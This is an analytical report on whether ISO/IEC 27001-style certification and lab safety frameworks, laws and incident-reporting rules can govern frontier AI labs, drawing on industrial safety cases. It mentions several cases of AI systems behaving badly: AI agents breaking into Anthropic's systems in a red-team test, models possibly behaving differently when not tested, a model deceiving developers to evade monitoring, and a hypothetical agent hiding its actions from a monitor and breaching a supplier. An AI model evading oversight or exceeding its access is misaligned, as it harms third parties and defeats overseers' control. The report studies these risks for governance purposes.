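EY CertifyPoint, a subsidiary of the accounting firm Ernst & Young, had audited and certified Equifax's processes for updating software, according to BIIA's *Equifax reported that its customer-required ISO certification from EY CertifyPoint was suspended*. The certificate therefore seems to have covered the process that failed, though not necessarily the particular system the attackers entered. Ernst & Young was also Equifax's financial auditor, and BIIA notes that financial auditors rely on ISO certificates when they assess controls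 over the systems behind a company's accounts. A weak ISO audit can therefore lead to misplaced confidence in a financial audit.

Equifax had found the underlying problem itself. *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2019) describes a 2015 internal audit that found a backlog of more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities. Equifax never carried out a follow-up audit to see whether staff had dealt with the causes, so it completed the Check step of the cycle but failed at the Act step. An outside auditor who asked for evidence of the effectiveness review under clause 10.2 would have had a good chance of discovering that failure.

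The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada later concluded that Equifax and its Canadian subsidiary had broken Canadian privacy law on every issue it examined, including safeguards. EY CertifyPoint suspended the certification only after the breach. Equifax says it now maintains all its ISO certifications.

The case shows that a company can hold a certificate without fixing a serious weakness that its own auditors have reported. One breach isn't enough to conclude that certification is useless, since a certified company might have suffered more breaches without it.

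### The intrusion at Anthropic

The case closest to this report's subject is more recent and did much less damage. On 26 October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers. By Cathedral's account, the agents reached salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages, including some about Anthropic's advanced models.

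Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that these systems held business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records. Anthropic said Cathedral did not reach users' conversations, source code or model weights.

Neither side is neutral. Cathedral sells security services, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic has an interest in making the intrusion look small. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

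Public information doesn't establish whether the affected systems were within the scope of Anthropic's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Anthropic lists the certificate on a support page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the service for developers, and tells readers to request the compliance documents separately. The human resources systems are probably in scope if the certificate covers the whole company, but could be outside it if the certificate covers only the running of those products. The user account records are the hardest to classify, because they concern customers of the certified products but may be stored in a sales system that the certificate doesn't cover.

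If the intrusion was outside the certificate's scope, the certificate covered too little of the company. Otherwise, certified controls failed, at least in part. The annex to ISO/IEC 27001 includes controls for managing suppliers, so if the certificate was broad, its auditors should have looked at how Anthropic checks the business software it buys.

Some controls did work. Anthropic said its monitoring flagged part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Inviting outsiders to look for weaknesses is also a good way to run the "Check" step. A company that doesn't do this might have the same weaknesses and never learn of them, so judging companies only by the number of intrusions found would penalise those that look.

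At OpenAI, also certified to ISO/IEC 27001, researchers found vulnerabilities that exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts, according to Yildirim. It is again unclear whether those accounts were within the certificate's scope.

### Injuries at certified workplaces

Workplace safety has much better data, because employers in many countries must record injuries. The most relevant research concerns OHSAS 18001, a British-led safety management standard that ISO 45001 has replaced. Like ISO/IEC 27001, it required certain processes rather than results, so it did not set a maximum injury rate.

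*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) tested whether certified American workplaces were safer. According to an earlier version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, the data combine certification records from some of the world's largest certification companies with injury records for individual workplaces from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, so the injury figures did not come from the firms that sell certificates.

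The researchers found that workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification, and that injury and illness cases fell by about 20% after certification, relative to comparable workplaces. This fall is the best evidence that certifying a management system can improve the outcome it targets. Customers gain from both effects, because certification helps them find safer employers even if it doesn't make employers safer. A regulator considering compulsory certification can count only on the fall in injuries and illnesses, because employers who wouldn't have chosen certification would have to get it too.

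The comparison can't rule out every other explanation. Employers chose when to seek certification, and some may have done so when new managers were already taking safety more seriously. Employers who volunteer may also benefit more from certification than others would, because they intend to act on the auditors' findings.

The results cover one standard in one country, which is too little evidence for the claim by Bureau Veritas, which sells such audits, that they apply to all occupational safety management systems. In Spain, certification was only loosely related to accident rates among 5,147 firms. Certificates there were more common in industries with worse accident records, which can make certification look less effective than it is. At six Iranian companies, injuries were no lower in certified years, although a 20% reduction could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

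Simple comparisons of certified and uncertified organisations tend to make certification look more effective. *Enhancing OSH Performance* used data from 100 organisations and found that those certified to ISO 45001 had lower injury rates and fewer deaths. Such a comparison can't show how the two groups differed before certification, which is also the problem with the second column of figures in the invented example.

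A quality standard might also affect safety. *From Quality Control to Labor Protection* (2017) argues that voluntary programmes aimed at a firm's internal practices can have effects well beyond their stated goals. For example, a factory that writes down its machine setup steps to reduce defects may also prevent some accidents.

In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) compared companies certified to ISO 9001 with similar uncertified ones, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The certified companies were much less likely to go out of business, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates declined slightly, but total injury costs did not. Matching accounts for observable differences such as size and industry, but not for the quality of a company's managers, which could explain both its certification and its survival.

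The difference between injury rates and injury costs matters for an AI lab. A few serious injuries can account for much of the total cost, so a company can have fewer injuries and still pay as much for them. The result is consistent with certification preventing minor accidents more often than major ones.

California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in hazardous industries for inspection at random, which lets researchers avoid the selection problem. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared these workplaces with similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. Because the selection was random, better management is unlikely to explain the difference. But the inspectors worked for a government agency that could impose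 fines, which a certification body can't, so the result supports outside inspection more than it supports certification.

### Do organisations run the cycle as described?

Research on certificates can't show whether the cycle produced the improvement, because an organisation can hold a certificate without running the cycle properly. Some direct evidence comes from health care, where hospitals often use Plan-Do-Study-Act (PDSA), the version Deming preferred, to improve things like infection rates and waiting times. A team is supposed to start with a small trial and use what it learns in the next cycle.

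*Systematic review of the application of the plan–do–study–act method to improve quality in healthcare* (Taylor, McNicholas and colleagues, 2014) covers 73 published projects. Fewer than 20% (14) fully documented a sequence of repeated cycles, and only 15% (11) reported using quantitative data at least monthly to decide how to proceed. Many also skipped the small trial and went straight to a large change, in effect running an ordinary one-off project under the method's name.

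A later review of 120 projects, *Can quality improvement improve the quality of care?* (Knudsen, Laursen and colleagues, 2019), found little improvement in how projects used the method. Of the 120 projects, 98% reported that care had improved, but only 27% had set a specific numerical aim and reached it. Seventy-two had documented their cycles well enough for a full analysis, and only three of those (4%) followed all four of the method's key features that the reviewers looked for.

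The 98% figure is hard to trust because teams are more likely to write up successes, and most wrote about their own work. Some of the low scores may be too harsh, because a team can run a careful trial and describe it badly. The two reviews show that users often don't follow PDSA, or at least leave no evidence that they did, so we can't learn much about the method from the reported improvements. Neither review shows that PDSA fails when people follow it.

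An auditor would catch some of these faults. ISO/IEC 27001 requires records, and a lab that couldn't show evidence of a second cycle would have trouble at its next audit. But this may improve the records more than the work they document. Among employers with certified safety systems, one small group put a lot of effort into procedures and little into specific measures to prevent accidents. Another small group made considerably less effort on safety than uncertified employers.

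A lab could have the same problem in a less obvious way. Suppose it retrains a model after an incident, changes the model's standing instructions and adds a filter, all in the same week. If the misbehaviour stops, the lab has planned, acted and checked, but it doesn't know which change helped. In a proper PDSA cycle, it would have written down its predictions beforehand and tested each change separately where it safely could. An auditor who wants to know whether a lab runs the cycle could ask for those predictions.

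### The Texas City refinery

An organisation can also check regularly but measure the wrong thing. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel published *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* in January 2007.

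The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls, cuts and vehicle collisions, which are frequent and usually hurt one person. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which are rare and can kill many people at once. Different precautions prevent them, so handrails and protective gloves can reduce falls and cuts without making a tank any less likely to overflow.

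BP had put a lot of effort into personal safety, and its injury rates had improved considerably. The panel concluded that managers mistakenly took these rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. The rates were improving and were easy to measure and compare between sites, so the company became more confident even though the danger remained.

BP also audited process safety, but the audits didn't correct this impression. According to the panel, the auditors focused mainly on whether the refineries had the management systems that process-safety rules required, and less on whether those systems worked well. The panel questioned the auditors' qualifications and BP's reliance on its own staff for audits. It also found that BP sometimes failed to follow up on problems identified by audits and earlier investigations, much as Equifax later failed to follow up on its vulnerabilities.

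The panel had the benefit of hindsight and reviewed BP's own safety system, so its findings are not a test of ISO certification. They also don't show that personal and process safety are unrelated, since careless management could damage both. But a company has to inspect its alarms and pressure valves to know their condition, because injury figures don't measure it.

### Frequent injuries and rare disasters

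The encouraging result on OHSAS 18001 depends on injuries being common. Researchers comparing two equally large groups of workers would need to observe about 350 injuries in the uncertified group and 280 in the certified one to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in injuries at the usual 5% significance level. At three injuries per 100 workers a year, fewer than 12,000 workers in each group would be enough to observe that many in a single year.

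Severe incidents at labs are much rarer. The table assumes that an uncertified lab has one every ten years (an invented rate) and that researchers can follow five certified and five uncertified labs.

| Effect of certification | Severe incidents needed in the uncertified group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% fewer incidents | About 350 | About 700 years |
| 50% fewer incidents | About 47 | About 94 years |

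The labs, their models and the standard would all change radically in that time. Such data would also come too late to guide a lab's own Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle. The absence of disasters at certified labs over the next few years will therefore be very weak evidence that certification works.

The evidence from workplaces applies best to failures that are frequent, easy to count and largely under staff control. A lab has many of these, such as skipped risk assessments, test environments left open to the internet and former contractors who still have access. As with workplace accidents, a named person can usually fix the cause and an auditor can check whether it stays fixed. It is reasonable to expect certification to reduce such failures somewhat, though nobody has measured by how much.

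The evidence applies poorly to a model's own behaviour. An employer who puts a guard on a saw knows why it will prevent injuries, and knows the saw works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. A lab that retrains a model often knows neither why the retraining would prevent a failure nor whether the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested, even for failures as easy to count as sandbox escapes.

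The Texas City findings are most useful for the rarest harms. Halving rude answers, factual errors and customer complaints might convince a lab that its models are becoming safer, without showing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The lab would need separate measures for that danger, such as how often experts get past its filters, how long a known gap stays open, and how many alerts staff leave unread. The Baker Panel similarly recommended that BP track signs of weakening protection as well as past accidents.

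These early indicators can also mislead. A refinery engineer can explain how a failed alarm leads to an overflow and then a fire, and can support the explanation with evidence from decades of accidents. For some of the harms that labs worry about most, how a weak safeguard would lead to disaster is still partly conjecture, so a lab could improve every indicator it has and still be wrong about which ones matter.

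Labs could at least test whether audits improve outcomes they can count, such as how often staff skip a required risk assessment, by randomly assigning some model updates to closer auditing. If staff normally skip 5% of assessments and closer auditing halves that, researchers would need about 900 updates in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A lab that makes 200 updates a year would take nine years to reach the total of 1,800, but five such labs together could do so in less than two.

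## What would have to be added, and which rules already add it?

Certification can probably reduce skipped assessments and forgotten repairs, but the management cycle would still need fixed limits on risk, checks triggered by events as well as dates, authority to stop, deadlines for reporting incidents, and disclosure to outsiders. Labs promise some of these in their safety frameworks, and laws and codes in California, New York and the European Union require others.

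METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
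| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |

Every framework METR read contains oversight, a process for updating, and safeguards against misuse. A management-system standard would also require oversight and updating. METR recorded only whether each element appears, so a vague promise counts the same as a strict one. Anthropic and Google have since replaced the versions METR read.

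The Oxford memo *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies' frameworks with risk management standards such as ISO 31000 and its AI version, ISO/IEC 23894. It finds the frameworks better at naming particular dangers, setting capability thresholds and stating what triggers a new test. Some frameworks also provide for incident reporting, which those two standards don't explicitly address. The standards are better at making an organisation define risk, justify its criteria and convert a test result into an estimate of how likely and severe the harm would be.

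For example, a framework may require stronger safeguards once a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon. A risk standard would also require the lab to explain why it chose that threshold and how much that help raises the chance of an attack.

The memo recommends combining the two, but it sets aside management-system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, so it doesn't establish whether certification would supply the missing rigour. It also compares documents rather than what labs do, and it finds the risk standards abstract and slow to change (ISO reviews its standards every five years).

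### Fixed limits on risk

ISO/IEC 27001 lets a lab choose its own limits. The developers' frameworks improve on this mainly by publishing thresholds. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels". A model reaches one of these levels if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers for several kinds of danger. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

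These thresholds determine when a lab must act, but not how much risk may remain afterwards. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", which OpenAI itself judges. Google may count the risk added by its own release as low if another company has already released a similar model with few protections. That is reasonable for one release, but if every lab reasons this way, each can use the least careful competitor to justify weaker protections.

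Anthropic changed its policy because of this competition. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing risk to acceptable levels whatever other labs did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful labs pause and others don't, the labs with the weakest protections will set the pace. The argument is plausible when competitors are close behind, but the change means that Anthropic's strictest limits bind nobody. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate.

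Labs also revise their thresholds. Anthropic updated its policy four times between April and July 2026. It changed its definition of automated AI research in two of those updates and its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in another. It says the AI research threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model neared the critical threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the threshold, so it didn't use the rewrite to avoid the limit. Still, outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a developer has clarified a limit or loosened it under pressure.

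The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds some discipline by requiring labs that sign the code to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a lab that breaks its own published commitments may break the law. Neither the code nor the law sets a maximum level of risk.

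A lab could add a simple protection itself by applying any loosened limit only to models whose training begins after the change. An auditor would then only need to compare the date of the change with the date training began.

### Checks triggered by events

Fixed dates alone can produce worse tests. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. The company once finished three days late, and Anthropic (2026) says the delay improved the results. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. The explanation is believable, though the company has an obvious interest in defending a missed deadline.

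Anthropic now reports on risk both on a schedule and when certain events occur. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

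Google assesses critical capabilities before a new model's first external release, with an exception for small, low-risk releases. After further training, it runs a less extensive check for material changes in capability, and repeats the full assessment only if a change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, because a model might otherwise cross a critical level before the next assessment.

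OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This saves work on a report that is about to become outdated, but customers may keep using the older model long after the new one arrives.

Some of these triggers would not cover a new tool permission. An agent that gains access to email can affect far more people even though its weights haven't changed. OpenAI's triggers include changes in how people use a model or connect it to other systems, whereas Google's rule for later versions is based on new capabilities or better performance.

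The US process-safety rule for plants that handle dangerous chemicals covers both kinds of change. Before altering chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, a plant must record the technical reason, the effect on safety, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. Only like-for-like replacements are exempt. Before starting a new or significantly modified unit, staff must confirm that the equipment matches its design, that procedures are ready and that operators have been trained.

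| Question before start-up | New model | Permission to send email |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a like-for-like replacement? | No, even if it has the same name and price | No, even though the weights are the same |
| What could go wrong? | New dangerous capabilities; different behaviour in the sandbox | False reports to strangers; leaked files |
| What must be ready? | Filters, monitoring and a way to restore the old model | A list of permitted recipients, a log and a way to revoke access |
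| How long will it last? | Until the lab withdraws the model | A 30-day trial, then a new decision |
| Who signs? | A manager outside the launch team | The owner of the risk from agents |

Under ISO/IEC 27001, a lab has to reassess its risks only if it considers a change significant. The chemical rule makes review the default, so a plant has to justify skipping it. A lab could treat running an identical copy of a model on more servers as a like-for-like replacement that needs no review, and review every other change, using a one-page form for small ones.

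The rule still depends on people following it. The US Chemical Safety Board found that BP restarted the Texas City unit that exploded in 2005 without a pre-start-up safety review. An audit that compared start-up dates with completed reviews could have caught such an omission beforehand.

### Authority to stop

ISO/IEC 27001 does not require a developer to halt a training run or a release, so the frameworks could add most here. The Astra case is the best evidence that they can affect a real decision. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI paused certain frontier training after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks.

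OpenAI's *Path to Astra* then confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the company's framework, a model at that level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. The threshold therefore had consequences, but the break-in had already happened by then, so it is hard to know how much the written rule contributed to the pause.

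日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research models now stop producing output within 35 seconds of a command, and that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The Hugging Face break-in lasted five days, so noticing the problem and deciding to act are likely to take much longer than 35 seconds. A lab should therefore name someone on duty at all times who can give the command without asking the executive responsible for the release, and decide in advance who can approve a restart.

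At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how it affects development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case for continuing relies heavily on risks other labs already create.

Anthropic's commitment to pause has become narrower. In its first policy, it promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current policy commits it to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. It may still pause at other times, but the policy doesn't require it to in a close race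 with at least one careless competitor, which is when commercial pressure would be greatest.

Google requires internal approval before externally releasing a model that has reached one of its levels, and before high-risk internal uses such as automating AI research. Its deployment safeguard requirements don't apply to further development, so failing to meet them would not in itself stop training.

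Labs that sign the EU code agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, and otherwise to take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model. The AI Act also lets the European Commission request a restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fine a provider that doesn't comply. California relies on fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports a cap of $1 million per violation. California's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For them, the maximum fine per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, which a lab under pressure to release could treat as a minor expense.

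### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The labs' frameworks contain few deadlines of their own for telling outsiders about an incident. OpenAI promises to investigate, find the root cause and report to the authorities "within the required deadlines". Google says it aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Anthropic promises its board quarterly updates on reported breaches of its policy and prompt notice of serious ones, but says only that it "may" tell the public.

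California's law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, although the governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Developers will then have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The report can be short. IRMI lists its contents as the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies,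 and whether it involved internal use of a model.

When the deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the governor said the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical incident has occurred. A lab that took six weeks to determine this could report 45 days after first noticing the problem and still be on time. A lab should therefore set its own deadline for making that determination.

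The EU code sets reporting deadlines according to the harm, counted from when the lab becomes aware of its model's involvement. A lab has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

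The state laws define a critical incident narrowly. New York's definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But the deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police would almost certainly not have qualified, so Anthropic could have waited 81 days to tell them without breaching either law's deadline. The Hugging Face break-in would more clearly have been reportable under the EU code, as a cybersecurity breach.

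Aviation has ways to learn from events too minor for such laws to cover. Safety management rules require airlines to let employees report hazards confidentially, even when nothing has gone wrong. In the United States, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can also report to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. To encourage reporting, the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

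A tester in a lab might notice that a new model had twice tried a password nobody had given it and failed both times. No harm has occurred, and perhaps no rule covers it, but if a central team received four similar reports that month, it could add a test before the release. An engineer working on a new tool permission might discover that a configuration mistake had briefly let an agent email people outside the company. If protected from blame, the engineer is more likely to report the mistake than to correct it quietly, and other teams can then check for the same one.

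Anthropic already accepts anonymous reports and promises to protect the people who make them, but the channel in its policy is for breaches of that policy, and a hazard can be worth reporting without one. Anonymity would be harder to maintain at a lab than in aviation, because perhaps only five people work on a particular test. An independent body that collected reports from several labs could hide their origin better and might spot a pattern that no single lab could see.

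### Disclosure to outsiders

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to The Next Web. The company also downgraded a verdict it had published in February. A certification auditor might have found that the filters were off, but the audit report would have been confidential. Regular publication informed the public, though only months after the problem began.

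Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists weaknesses in its reasoning, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. The list helps outside experts decide which claims to examine, but a company can acknowledge uncertainty without letting anyone else check its evidence.

Outside review is therefore more valuable. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses its automated-research threshold and the report omits information an outside safety researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic chooses them, with the trust's approval, and says this kind of review is still an experiment. OpenAI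 says only that it "may" seek advice from outside experts.

Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its policy's main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it has much the same limitation as a certification audit.

The law adds some mandatory disclosures. Under SB 53, large developers must publish their framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they notify it of another reasonable schedule. New York will require large developers to file a statement with contact and ownership details before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. Under the EU code, developers send detailed reports to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may receive only a summary.

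Labs have serious reasons not to publish more. A full account of how experts got past a bioweapons filter would help the next attacker, and details of training methods are valuable to competitors. These are mostly reasons to keep material from the public, and a lab has a much weaker case for withholding it from trusted outside reviewers. Anthropic shows unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and discloses where it has removed something from the public version. California permits redactions but requires the developer to describe and justify them.

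### The intervals compared

The table compares the duties under ISO/IEC 27001 and its certification rules with the labs' own promises and the external rules. New York's deadlines apply from January 2027.

| Duty | ISO/IEC 27001 and certification | Labs' frameworks | Laws and codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the whole system or framework | Internal audits and management reviews when the lab chooses; outside audit every calendar year | Google and OpenAI: at least yearly; Anthropic: outside procedural review about yearly | EU code and SB 53: at least yearly |
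| Update the risk assessment | At intervals the lab chooses | Anthropic: Risk Report every 3–6 months; OpenAI: decision on updates every 6 months | EU code: every 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions; SB 53: summary on internal use every 3 months, or another agreed schedule |
| Assess or report on a new model | Assessment when a significant change is proposed or occurs | Google: before first external release; Anthropic: analysis on release if significantly more capable | EU code: report normally due by release; SB 53: report by release |
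| Publish a changed framework | No duty | OpenAI: within 30 days; Anthropic: by the date it takes effect | SB 53: within 30 days |
| Report imminent danger to life | No deadline | No separate deadline | SB 53 and RAISE: 24 hours |
| Report other serious incidents | No deadline | OpenAI: by the legal deadline | RAISE: 72 hours; SB 53: 15 days; EU code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Follow up a report | No deadline | No deadline | EU code: every 4 weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |

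The state deadlines may not last. Cooley noted in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress did so, a lab that had written these deadlines into its management system would still keep them, because its internal auditors would have to check them as the lab's own requirements.

### A year at one lab

Suppose Alder, the stricter of the two invented labs, is a large developer subject to both state laws and has signed the EU code. It also adopts Anthropic's reporting interval and the process-safety reviews. In 2027 it releases four models and has one incident, in which an agent doing ordinary programming work hides its actions from a monitor and breaks into a supplier's computers. Alder decides that this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, so both state laws apply to the incident.

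| Date in 2027 | What Alder does | What ISO/IEC 27001 requires | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Sets risk limits and plans its internal audits | Both, but Alder chooses the limits and frequency | EU code: measurable tiers, one of them not yet reached |
| 16 February | Releases model 1 | Risk assessment, if the change is significant | Process safety: sign-off before start-up; EU code and SB 53: reports by release |
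| 31 March | Audits itself; sends California a summary | Audit | SB 53: quarterly summary |
| 20 April | Lets agents send email | Risk assessment, if the change is significant | Process safety: written review |
| 18 May | Releases model 2 | As for model 1 | As for model 1 |
| 30 June | Audits itself; sends a summary; publishes a risk report; checks older model reports | Audit | SB 53: summary; Anthropic's policy: risk report; EU code: six-monthly check |
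| 5 July | Discovers the break-in; the person on duty stops the agent | Containing the incident and dealing with the consequences | Alder's own rule: authority to stop |
| 7 July | Determines that the incident is critical; starts an investigation | Finding the cause | Process safety: start within 48 hours |
| 10 July | Reports to New York and the EU's AI Office | Nothing | RAISE: 72 hours from determination; EU code: 5 days from awareness |
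| 20 July | Reports to California on the last permitted day | Nothing | SB 53: 15 days from discovery |
| 7 August | Updates the AI Office | Nothing | EU code: 4 weeks |
| 20 August | Completes its repairs and resolves the incident | Corrective action | Nothing with a fixed date |
| 14 September | Releases model 3 | As for model 1 | As for model 1 |
| 30 September | Audits itself; sends a summary | Audit | SB 53: quarterly summary |
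| 19 October | Sends the AI Office its final report on the last permitted day | Nothing | EU code: 60 days from resolution |
| 8 November | Holds a management review, then an outside audit | Management review | Certification rules: one outside audit a year |
| 22 November | Releases model 4 | As for model 1 | As for model 1 |
| 15 December | Checks whether the August repairs still work | Review of effectiveness | Nothing with a fixed date |
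| 31 December | Audits itself; sends a summary; publishes a risk report; reviews its framework | Audit | SB 53: summary and yearly review; Anthropic's policy: risk report; EU code: yearly review |

ISO/IEC 27001 requires something on 15 of these 19 dates but doesn't set any of the dates. The outside rules set the urgent deadlines in July. The standard is more useful later in the year, because it requires Alder to check that its repairs worked even after every regulator has its report.

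Meeting all these duties would be expensive, and monitoring would probably cost more than paperwork. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. If that applied to $1 billion of Alder's computing, monitoring would cost $200 million, while twenty compliance staff at $400,000 each would cost $8 million. Delay could cost more than either if a competitor released first, which is a reason to apply the same rules to every frontier lab.

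The calendar could also encourage box-ticking. Alder sends five reports about one incident, and the people who understand it best also have to fix its cause. Anthropic's experience with testing every three months suggests that such duties can crowd out better work. Alder could reduce the burden by keeping one factual record and adapting it for each regulator. OpenAI does something similar by using a single framework document for both California and the EU.

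An auditor can test for box-ticking by checking whether any review delayed, narrowed or stopped a change. Alder reviewed five changes in 2027, counting the email permission. If careful reviewers would object to one change in four, there is a 24% chance (0.75⁵) that they would object to none of the five, so one year without objections is weak evidence of box-ticking. For 15 changes over three years, the chance falls to about 1%. If all 15 pass without objection, the auditor should ask whether the reviewers are able to say no.
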